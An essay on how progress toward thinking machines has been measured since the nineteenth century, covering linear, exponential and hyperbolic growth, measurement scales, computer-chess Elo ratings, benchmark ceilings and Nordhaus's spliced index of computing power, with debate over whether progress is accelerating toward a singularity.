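# Measuring progress toward thinking machines since the nineteenth century, and whether it is speeding up

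## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

Progress toward thinking machines is the growth, over about two centuries, in how much of people's mental work machines can also do. Observers have announced the arrival of thinking machines since at least 1847. The dispute is over whether progress has gone at a steady rate since the nineteenth century or has sped up. If the rate is steady, even if it is very fast, forecasters can simply extend the past trend. A rising rate brings every forecast date closer, and since the 1960s some writers have argued that it leads to a singularity, a hypothesised period in which self-reinforcing machine intelligence makes technical change extremely fast.

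### The machines

In 1642 Blaise Pascal built the first mechanical calculator that survives, using interlocking wheels. Such devices stayed curiosities for a long time, and the economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that the world produced fewer than 100 working calculating machines before 1800. In 1820 Thomas de Colmar patented his arithmometer, a piano-sized machine that could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and production had reached about 500 by 1865. Meanwhile, Charles Babbage designed but never finished two machines, the Difference Engine and the Analytical Engine. The Analytical Engine was the first design for a programmable digital computer.

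Herman Hollerith built a tabulator that counted the 1890 United States census using punched cards, which had controlled looms since 1804. In a government test it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, though it could not subtract, multiply or divide. Electronic computing began with the ENIAC in 1946, and the microprocessor followed in 1971.

From the 1950s, programmers also wrote symbolic AI programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols to perform tasks such as proving a theorem or choosing a chess move. Machine learning replaced most of those hand-written rules with statistical fitting to examples, and it has dominated the field since the early 2010s. It led to the AI agents of 2026, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's recent feats the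 translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, for which the AI also drafted patches.

About 250 years separate Pascal's calculator from Hollerith's tabulating machine, and 80 years separate the ENIAC from agents that write software. The shorter second gap is not enough to show that progress is accelerating, because the gaps depend on which machines we choose and don't measure how much progress was made in each period.

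### Kinds of growth

Suppose that a machine scores 1 on some measure, and compare three invented histories of what happens next.

| Scores in successive periods | Amount added | Multiplied by | Logarithmic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 1, 2, 8, 64 | 1, 6, 56 | 2, 4, 8 | 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 |

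The series 1, 2, 3, 4 shows linear growth, in which each period adds the same amount. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 shows exponential growth, in which each period multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so the percentage growth rate is constant, here at 100%. Both series grow at a "constant rate", the first in amounts and the second in percentages, but after ten steps the linear series reaches 11 and the exponential one reaches 1,024. The linear series is slowing down in percentage terms, from 100% to 50% to 33%, while the exponential series is speeding up in amounts added. People who disagree about whether technology is "accelerating" may simply be measuring growth in different terms, some in amounts and others in percentages.

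In the series 1, 2, 8, 64, the multiplying factor doubles at each step, from 2 to 4 to 8. This is faster-than-exponential growth, and after ten steps the series has passed 36 quadrillion.

Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is another way to tell these apart. It lengthens under linear growth, stays fixed under exponential growth and shortens under growth faster than exponential. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that a quantity growing 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and one growing 3% a year in about 23.

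Ordinary percentages are awkward for growth as fast as modern computing's, so economists often use the logarithmic growth rate, which is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. The two measures nearly agree when growth is slow but differ widely when it is fast. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% in the ordinary sense but has a logarithmic rate of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Halving every year gives −0.693, so doubling and halving are symmetrical, whereas in percentages they are +100% and −50%. Dividing 0.693 by the logarithmic rate gives the doubling time in years. Nordhaus reports that computing performance per dollar has improved by 45% a year since 1945. He means a logarithmic rate, so the doubling time is a little over 18 months, but a reader who took the figure for an ordinary percentage would get 22 months.

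Hyperbolic growth is a special case of faster-than-exponential growth, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, a quantity equal to 100 divided by the number of years left until some date is 1 a century before that date, 2 fifty years before and 4 twenty-five years before. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a hundred years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two millennia of world population, and that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth had stopped following the curve by the 1970s, and the date has now passed without population becoming infinite.

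It is tempting to assume that all faster-than-exponential growth has such a date built into it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it does not, and that the impression comes from a habit of modelling. Economists usually write growth as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the quantity, k is a constant and r sets how strongly the present level feeds further growth. With r at 0 the growth is linear, with r at 1 it is exponential, and with any r above 1 it is hyperbolic. Within this family there is nothing between exponential growth and a date with infinity. But nothing obliges the world to follow this family. Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so the growth does outrun every exponential. To find when A becomes infinite, one adds up the time that each small step of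 the climb takes, which is dA divided by A log A. That sum has no finite total. The quantity grows at a ferocious pace for ever and is finite on every date, as is the invented series 1, 2, 8, 64.

### Computing power and capability

The choice of which growing quantity to measure matters at least as much as the choice of curve. Computing power is the number of standard calculations a device performs per second. Nordhaus's historical index sets calculation by hand at 1, roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80. Price-performance is computing power per unit of money, corrected for inflation. Capability is what a machine can do on stated tasks, however fast it calculates.

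Nordhaus acknowledges the gap between speed and capability, likening his index to a comparison of mice and men by how well they move around, which leaves out most of the "higher" functions. Measures of capability try to include those functions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a horizon of four minutes on METR's 228 software tasks. This figure applies to software tasks of a particular design and may not hold for cooking or diplomacy.

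More computing power tends to bring more capability. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the gains in performance. They also found that linear gains in performance took exponential increases in computing power, so the same history can show exponential growth by one measure and linear growth by the other. For AI in general, Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in computing power would produce linear growth in new capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

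The whole enquiry is difficult because progress toward thinking machines is a matter of capability, while the numerical record that goes back to 1850 measures computing power.

### Three claims that often travel together

The mildest claim is that machines improve exponentially. Nordhaus's figures support it for computing power since the 1940s, and METR supports it for the capability of recent AI systems. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's reading and fits the same data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then flattens. On this account, the basic abilities of language models had already levelled off, and better step-by-step reasoning kept overall capability rising for a while.

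A stronger claim is that the percentage rate of improvement is itself rising. Computing power that doubled every 18 months forever would improve exponentially, but its percentage rate of improvement would be constant, not rising. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, makes the stronger claim about computing and about technology in general. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling fast, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

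Another disputed claim is that the rise will end in a singularity. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in 1965, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Felten, in his Princeton CITP post, sees no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. He also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, which seems to be an overstatement. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied beneath the post that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then at 0.1%, then at 1%. His example supports the possibility of a rising percentage rate, but it is weak evidence for a singularity, since population growth sped up for millennia and then slowed without one.

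### The word "singularity"

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of "singularity", among them accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Another is the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow down, so in this sense a slowdown would be evidence that the singularity had come. A further meaning is literally infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg remarks few if any people find plausible. Kurzweil's singularity is instead a near-vertical stretch of growth in which the rates remain finite.

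In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now "in the singularity", but in a podcast released on 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports the July remark alongside an objection from Brian Jackson, an analyst, that AI systems had not begun to set their own goals or sustain themselves. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. Without one, nobody can tell which of Altman's statements was wrong.

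A neutral definition of the technological singularity is a period in which self-reinforcing machine intelligence makes technical change extremely fast, but not necessarily infinitely fast. Measurement can show whether growth rates are rising, and perhaps whether machines are causing the rise. But the definition gives no threshold for "extremely fast", so whether a given rate qualifies remains a matter of judgement.

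### What an estimator has to decide

Measuring the rate of progress requires a series of choices, each of which limits the next.

1. What to measure: computing power, price-performance, or capability on named tasks. Ord warns that whether growth counts as faster than exponential often depends on this choice.
2. Which scale to use, that is, whether equal additions or equal percentages count as equal progress. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 is exponential as it stands and linear once one takes logarithms.
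3. Which machines to include, and how to date them. Babbage's Analytical Engine belongs to the 1830s as a design, but no working machine of its kind existed until about a century later.
4. How to join measurements that have no test in common. The speed of addition ranks the calculators of 1900 quite well and is useless for ranking the agents of 2026. The usual remedy is splicing, which links two series through machines or periods that they share. Where nothing overlaps, the estimator has to fall back on lists of milestones or on the judgement of people who knew the field.
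5. Which curves to compare. A steady exponential is one candidate and an S-curve is another. A trend break, a date at which growth moves from one roughly steady rate to another, can look much like a continuously rising rate over 150 years of patchy data, yet only the continuously rising rate gives a reason to expect further acceleration.
6. Whether to correct for effort. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient, while spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold. The spending is real, but it is a different thing from ideas getting better.
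7. Whether to project the result forward, and how far. The population curve of 1960 fitted two thousand years of history and failed within twenty years of its publication.

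## Choosing a measure of progress and a scale

Researchers have tried at least six ways of measuring progress toward thinking machines, and each of them leaves something out.

| Measure | What it captures | How far back it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | Raw speed of arithmetic | About 1850 | What the calculations achieve |
| Cost per calculation | How much calculation a buyer can afford | About 1850 | What the calculations achieve |
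| Scores on tasks | Skill at a named task | 1957 for chess, about 2020 for broad tests of language models | Every other task, and any skill beyond the top score |
| Length of task completed | How long a piece of work a system can finish | 2019 | Work that nobody can easily time or mark |
| Distance to human level | How much remains before machines match people | As far back as anyone recorded an opinion | Unevenness between one skill and another |
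| Economic effect | Usefulness in production | The 1970s, for information technology | Skill that does not yet change what anyone buys |

Calculations per second measure the same thing for a clerk as for a supercomputer, so Nordhaus could put both on one index. But a faster machine is not always more capable. According to the LessWrong essay *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-coded knowledge and gained nothing from a faster processor. Cost per calculation has the same weakness and also needs a reliable series of prices. When Thompson and colleagues compared published indexes of computing prices with the actual costs of game-playing systems, none of the indexes matched even roughly.

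METR reports the length of task a system can complete, which it calls a time horizon. This measure is in working hours, a unit everyone understands, but its record is short, and someone has to time skilled people on every task.

Measuring progress by distance to human level assumes that ability lies on a single scale, with people at one point on it. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. A machine can be far above human level at one skill and far below it at another, so its distance from human level depends on how much weight each skill gets.

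Economic effect can be measured across all tasks at once, in money. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology has contributed more than a third of all productivity improvement since 1974. But economic value can rise very unevenly as skill improves. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten models a single task and finds that nearly all the value arrives in a brief interval after AI passes human performance. He admits that the model omits a good deal, such as better work on one task making other tasks easier. Still, if he is even roughly right, steady improvement would appear in economic statistics as a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

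### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether a measure can show exponential growth depends on what its numbers mean. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members argued for seven years and never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, concluded that they were disagreeing about what "measurement" means, and he sorted scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information.

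An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the hardness scale for minerals, a mineral numbered 4 is harder than one numbered 3, but the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 4 and 5. Any other numbers in the same order would rank the minerals equally well.

An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero, so the ratio between two values depends on where zero is placed. Temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius is the usual example. A reading of 90 °F is twice a reading of 45 °F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, and the first is more than four times the second.

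A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length, weight and counts do. One can change the unit and nothing else, so a plank that is twice as long in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. (Stevens also has a nominal scale, in which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.)

A claim of linear growth needs at least an interval scale because it compares amounts added, while a claim of exponential growth needs a ratio scale because it compares percentages. For example, a measure that reads 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive periods grows by 100% each period. If someone moves its zero so that the readings become 101, 102, 104, 108, the steps still double, but the percentage growth is now about 1%, then 2%, then 4%. The same machines now appear to be improving faster than exponentially.

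A ranking alone cannot support any claim about the shape of growth. The invented histories 1, 2, 3, 4; 1, 2, 4, 8; and 1, 2, 8, 64 show very different growth but give the same ranking, since each describes four machines that improve in order. An order-preserving change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, or a curve into a straight line. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales.

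The lack of a metric weakens sceptics' claims as much as enthusiasts'. Kelly writes that he found no evidence of intelligence increasing exponentially, and the experts he asked agreed that nobody had a metric for it. But without a metric, he can't say that it is growing linearly either. Kurzweil told him that AI improves by adding levels to a hierarchy, and that each new level requires an exponential improvement in computation and complexity, so the levels accumulate linearly. That is linear growth only if the levels are equal steps, and nobody has measured whether they are.

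Stevens was not strict about his own rules. He noted that psychologists routinely break them by averaging ordinal scores, and often get fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software adopted his categories without answering decades of criticism. Relaxing the rules is probably harmless for many purposes, but it does harm here because whether progress is accelerating depends on the spacing of the numbers.

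Computing power is measured on a ratio scale, so percentages are usually the sensible way to track it. In a comment on Felten's first post for Princeton CITP, Kevin Kenny pointed out that an extra 100 operations a second would be negligible on a machine that performs billions. The same increase would have been enormous for a clerk with a ledger.

### Computer chess since the 1950s

Chess has one of the longest records of machines getting better at a task that people find hard. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first discussion of chess as a problem for computers. Alan Turing soon wrote a chess-playing algorithm, but he had no machine that could run it, so he worked out each move by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes. By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program that played whole games on an IBM mainframe. Ten years later MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament,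 where it drew one game and lost four.

IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second, won the first game of its February 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). A heavily upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. (Thompson and colleagues wrongly date this victory to 1996.) AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the rematch as the point when chess programs became superhuman.

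The usual measure of chess skill is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation. It turns the gap between two players' ratings into a prediction of their results. If one player leads by D points, then

odds = 10^(D/400)

where the odds are the number of points the stronger player can expect for each point that the weaker one gets, and a draw gives half a point to each. A lead of 100 rating points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 64% of the points. A lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1.

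The Elo formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would change no prediction. The zero is therefore arbitrary, which makes Elo an interval scale, and it makes no sense to call a program rated 3600 twice as good as a player rated 1800. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, provides an example from chess programs. On a list for one version of chess with shuffled starting positions, Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 and Dragon 3.3 is rated 3998. On a list for another shuffled version, they are rated 3829 and 3734. Both ratings are 264 points lower on the second list, but the gap between the programs is still 95 points. Not every gap stays the same, however. Halogen 16 trails Stockfish by 198 points on one list and by 121 on the other.

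Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2019. Their series uses games between programs and people up to 2006 and games between programs after that, because people were no longer a useful test. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) also combines two sets of ratings, from Chess.com and the Swedish Chess Computer Association. Joining two sets of ratings can create a false jump in the series if their scales have different zero points.

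The Swedish list on its own avoids that problem. AI Impacts found that the best program's rating on it rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018, except for one notable jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress. Around that time, the Swedish testers moved some programs to faster computers just as a strong new program arrived, so better software explains only part of the jump.

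A straight line in Elo can be a curve on another scale. If a program gains a steady 25 points a year and keeps playing an opponent that started as its equal and never improves, its expected score rises by less each year as it approaches 100%.

| Years | Rating lead | Odds | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 16 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 24 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
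| 32 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating lead grows linearly, while the odds grow exponentially because each year multiplies them by 10^(25/400), or about 1.15. Progress seems to be coming to a halt when measured by the share of points won, which rises by 26, 15, 6 and then 2 percentage points. Someone could therefore describe this one program as improving steadily, exponentially or more and more slowly, and cite a column of the table for each description. At the historical rate of 37.6 points a year, the odds against a fixed opponent grow by about 24% a year.

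### What more computing power bought

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would take 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead would take a million, because each extra move multiplies the work by ten. If each extra move also adds about the same number of rating points, then each tenfold increase in computing power will raise the rating by about the same amount.

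The record of chess programs fits this account well. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 242 Elo points, and that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that comes to about 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 they actually gained.

Programmers were improving their methods over the same decades in which machines got faster, and a correlation can't separate the two effects, so the 88% shouldn't be read as hardware's share of the credit. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power. Better software must therefore have made a large difference. Experiments are better evidence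 that speed itself helps. *AI in chess* (Adrien, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who worked on the leading chess program Belle in the 1980s, found that exponential increases in computing power raised playing strength linearly. The Deep Blue team likewise expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase.

The other fields that Thompson and colleagues studied give a similar picture, with varying amounts of evidence behind it:

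- In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power went with 246 Elo points, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.
- In United States weather forecasting, it went with a third of a degree Fahrenheit off the error in temperature forecasts. The error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.
- In protein folding, it went with 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy. This figure comes from only five systems.
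- In oil exploration, it went with a rise of 43 percentage points in BP's drilling success, after allowing for wells getting harder to find. The researchers had meant to study four companies but found usable data for one.

The linear fit assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to a score. Thompson and colleagues also ran the analysis on the logarithm of each score, which tests whether each tenfold increase brings the same percentage gain instead. For chess the logarithm fits worse, explaining 80% of the variation instead of 88%. For Go it fits better, at 63% instead of 49%. The two fit about equally well for three-day weather forecasts (92% with the logarithm and 94% without) and protein folding (88% and 87%). Taking the logarithm of an Elo rating is doubtful, however, because adding 1,000 to every rating would change the answer. Stevens allowed logarithms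 only on ratio scales. Forecast errors qualify because an error of zero degrees means no error.

So computing power clearly had diminishing returns in all these fields, but whether the gains look linear depends partly on the choice of score. If the chess result is expressed in odds instead of rating points, ten times the computing power multiplied the odds of winning by about four.

### Felten's argument from chess

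In January 2018 Felten used the record of computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. His second post for Princeton CITP shows computer chess ratings rising in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. He suggests that designing better machines may be like chess, with exponential improvements in the designer bringing only linear improvements in its designs. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than linear. Felten finds this very plausible but does not claim to know it. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the findings of Thompson and colleagues in a similar way, as Harris's *Summary* of his paper explains.

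Some readers replied that linear gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten responds by defining an alternative rating, ExpElo, as the exponential of the Elo rating. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and ExpElo predicts the same results from the ratio. Game results therefore cannot be used to show that one scale is right and the other wrong, yet a history that is linear in Elo is exponential in ExpElo.

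Felten still prefers Elo because chess officials chose it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the United States federation sorts players into classes of equal width, 200 points each. That is good evidence that nobody rigged the scale, but weaker evidence that 200 points represents the same difference in intelligence at the top as at the bottom.

The choice of scale affects Felten's argument. Suppose that machine design follows the chess record measured in odds, so that a designer ten times better makes progress four times as fast. The rate of improvement is then proportional to intelligence to the power 0.6, which is Ord's growth formula with r at 0.6, and intelligence grows roughly as T to the power 2.5. That is much faster than linear, though slower than any exponential. Felten's conclusion that there would be no explosion still holds, but his description of growth as "barely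 more than linear" does not. Both calculations assume that designing machines resembles chess, which neither can test.

A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected more radically that players can only be ordered from worse to better, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but he may have conceded too much. Elo ratings also predict how often A will beat C from the results of A against B and B against C, and those predictions can be wrong. Game results therefore determine the odds, but whether equal progress means equal additions to the rating or to the odds depends on what the measure is for.

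### Tests that top out

Chess skill has a limit, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten shows how to estimate how close a player is to it. Suppose Alice makes a wrong move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves for each side. She then makes about one mistake every two games. Against a perfect opponent, she plays half of her games without a mistake and draws them, so she earns at least 25% of the points, which puts her within 200 rating points of perfection. Felten cites Ken Regan's estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, and expected in 2018 that progress would flatten within a few years.

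Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit at about 4000. He believes that chess is a draw with best play, so no opponent can score more than half the points against a strong enough program. Stockfish's rating of 4093 on one of the lists that Banks reports doesn't refute either estimate, because that list covers a variant of chess and sets its own zero point.

Yearly gains on a test must shrink as scores approach the maximum, however fast the machines are improving. El Louadi (2025) overlooks this in *Humanity in the Age of AI* when he concludes that research effort is bringing diminishing returns. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to $250 billion in 2025.

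But no system can score above 100%, so one that already scores 90% cannot gain another 16.1 points. Converting percentages to odds, here the number of right answers for each wrong one, removes most of the distortion. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80%, 9 to 1 at 90%, and 19 to 1 at 95%. Going from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and going from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.11. These are nearly equal improvements, though one adds ten points and the other five. Each step also halves the number of wrong answers.

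Under the same conversion, gains of 16.1 and 3.6 points could represent the same rate of progress, so the fall from one to the other means little by itself. For example, with invented starting scores, a gain of 16.1 points from 45% multiplies the odds by 1.92, and a gain of 3.6 points from 92% multiplies them by 1.89.

This does not prove that progress on MMLU was steady, because odds can also mislead near the top of a test. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect system scores about 95%, and its odds stop rising at 19 to 1. On a test of 1,000 questions, going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten, but the change comes from only nine questions. The last questions that systems learn to answer may also be much harder than the rest. The spending figures are a separate problem, because they cover a whole industry that was not spending its money to raise one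 exam score. El Louadi may be right that returns to research were falling, but scores on this test were already too close to the maximum to show it.

### What a usable scale needs

To distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth, we need a scale with an anchored unit, one that corresponds to something outside the test. That could be a calculation, an hour of skilled work or a given change in the odds of winning. A percentage mark usually isn't anchored, since examiners can change it by swapping easy questions for hard ones. Felten defends error rates in image recognition as a natural measure, and they do at least have a true zero, but a 5% error rate on clear photographs is a different achievement from 5% on blurred ones.

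The scale must also show differences among both very weak and very strong systems. On an exam with four options per question, a system that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, so early progress can be as hard to see as late progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of different difficulty into one scale, so that harder tests can still measure progress once systems get nearly everything right on easier ones.

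Finally, the unit has to mean the same thing in every period the record covers. Chess largely meets this requirement because its rules have not changed for centuries, although its ratings are comparable only among players linked by games. The working hour is a less stable unit because better tools shorten the time a skilled person needs for the same task. Calculations per second meet all three requirements, from the clerks of 1850 to the data centres of 2026, but they measure only speed.

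## Building a record of computing power from 1850

Nobody kept a running record of how fast people and machines could calculate, so economists have had to assemble one afterwards. Nordhaus published the most careful long series in 2007. It covers 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), covers 187 devices and has an appendix that gives the speed, price and sources for each machine, so readers can check much of his arithmetic.

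*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) analyses six other long series, collected by Koh and Magee, five of which start in the nineteenth century. Coyle and Hampton followed Nordhaus's approach for the twenty-first century, matching processors' test scores to prices scraped from the web.

### The yardsticks

An ideal index of computing power would cover everything people use computers for and weight each task by its economic importance. Nordhaus found almost no information on how that mix of tasks changed over time, so he counted standard calculations per second instead. He changed the calculations as machines improved, which he compares to giving three-year-olds and prospective graduate students different tests.

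| Yardstick | Years of use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Addition time | To about 1944 | How quickly a device adds two numbers |
| Moravec's measure | Mainly before the 1980s | Information delivered per second |
| Knight's formula | 1944–1972 | Speed, memory, and time spent on input and output |
| MIPS | 1944–1980s | Millions of instructions per second |
| Test programs | From 1984 | Time to complete set tasks |

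Addition time is a suitable measure for the early devices because almost every commercial machine before the Second World War was built to add. For a fair comparison, the machines have to add numbers of the same length. Where a machine couldn't multiply, Nordhaus assumed its operator multiplied by repeated addition.

The computer scientist Hans Moravec defined computing power as the information a machine delivers per second. Information here means surprise. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits, so the toss of a fair coin carries one bit and a result known in advance carries none. Nordhaus gives the formula as

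power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

where the word length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the machine handles. The top line is roughly the information in each operation, and the bottom line is the average time per operation if there are seven additions for every multiplication.

The formula gives about 1 for hand calculation. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 takes an average of (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1 seconds per operation. A five-digit number is 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus assigns hand calculation a memory of one decimal digit, or 3.3 bits. The numerator is therefore 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, and dividing it by 16.1 gives 0.99.

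Moravec assumed the ratio of seven to one. In 1966 Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation used real workloads instead, counting the operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. His formula multiplies memory by word length (less seven) and divides by the time for calculation, input and output. Nordhaus takes the square root of the result in his 2002 summary of the formula, but the 2007 article omits the root. With the root, quadrupling a machine's memory doubles its score instead of quadrupling it. Knight's data seem to be lost, so nobody can easily check them to settle such questions.

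MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, is a processor's clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles each instruction needs. A processor that runs ten million cycles a second and needs two for each instruction runs at 5 MIPS. But adding two short numbers counts as much as dividing two long ones. Nordhaus likens MIPS to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute, without regard to speed or fuel economy. The best MIPS figures, though, were weighted using computer centres' records of which instructions their machines ran, and Nordhaus considers those figures the closest anyone has come to the ideal index.

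From 1984 the record relies on test programs. The first was Dhrystone, a short artificial program. Its scores are relative to the VAX 11-780, a late-1970s computer that counts as exactly 1 MIPS. The SPEC tests followed in the 1990s. The 2000 edition includes chess, word processing, face recognition, a simulated car crash and quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks. SPEC gives each task the same weight, although some, such as quantum chromodynamics, are rare in household use.

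### Splicing the yardsticks together

Splicing two series relies on machines that appear in both. For example, if machine A has a score only on an old test and machine C has one only on a new test, they can be compared through machine B, which has scores on both.

| Machine | Old test | New test | Spliced series, in old-test units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 10 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| C | – | 60 | 480 |

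B's two scores imply that one point on the new test is worth eight on the old one. C's 60 points on the new test are therefore worth 480 on the old one, which makes C 48 times as powerful as A, although the two machines have no test in common.

The answer depends heavily on B. If a fourth machine had scored 50 on the old test and 5 on the new one, its conversion factor would be 10, and C would be 60 times as powerful as A. Someone with scores for both machines would normally average the two factors, but the disagreement suggests that the tests measure different things. Errors also multiply from one join to the next. Five joins that are each 20% too high would exaggerate the total gain by a factor of about 2.5.

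Nordhaus describes one of his splices in the notes to the 2002 version. Phister had extended Knight's scores to later machines, but only for commercial work. In the scores for 1951 to 1966, the commercial score averaged 0.84 times the overall score, so Nordhaus joined the two sets using that ratio. He then multiplied the joined series by 22.74, a mean ratio he had calculated after discarding outliers. For many machines, he took the geometric mean of the result and Moravec's measure.

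Scores on either side of these joins may not be comparable. The VAX 11-780 should score 1 in the 2002 version, since it defines the unit, but the appendix lists it at 6.38. That entry comes from the Moravec and Knight formulas, while the entries for later VAX machines come from test programs. The VAX 750 of 1983 scores 0.65, so it appears to be a tenth as powerful as the 11-780 when it was about two-thirds as powerful. If scores before a join are too high, as in this case, progress across it looks too slow.

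The estimated gap between hand calculation and modern machines also changed. In the 2002 figures, the VAX 11-780, which has a defined score of 1, is about 27 million times as powerful as a person with a pencil. By 2007 Nordhaus had raised this to 150 million, or 5.5 times as much. Yet he had also assumed a faster person than in 2002, when the standard allowed ten seconds for an addition and two minutes for a multiplication. That change alone would have lowered the ratio. Spread over 156 years, a factor of 5.5 amounts to about one percentage point of growth a year.

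### From speed to cost

To find the cost of a calculation, Nordhaus divided the hourly cost of running a machine by the number of calculations it does in an hour. For the hourly cost, he took 10% of the machine's price a year for interest and another 10% for wear and obsolescence, spread these over an assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs such as operators' wages.

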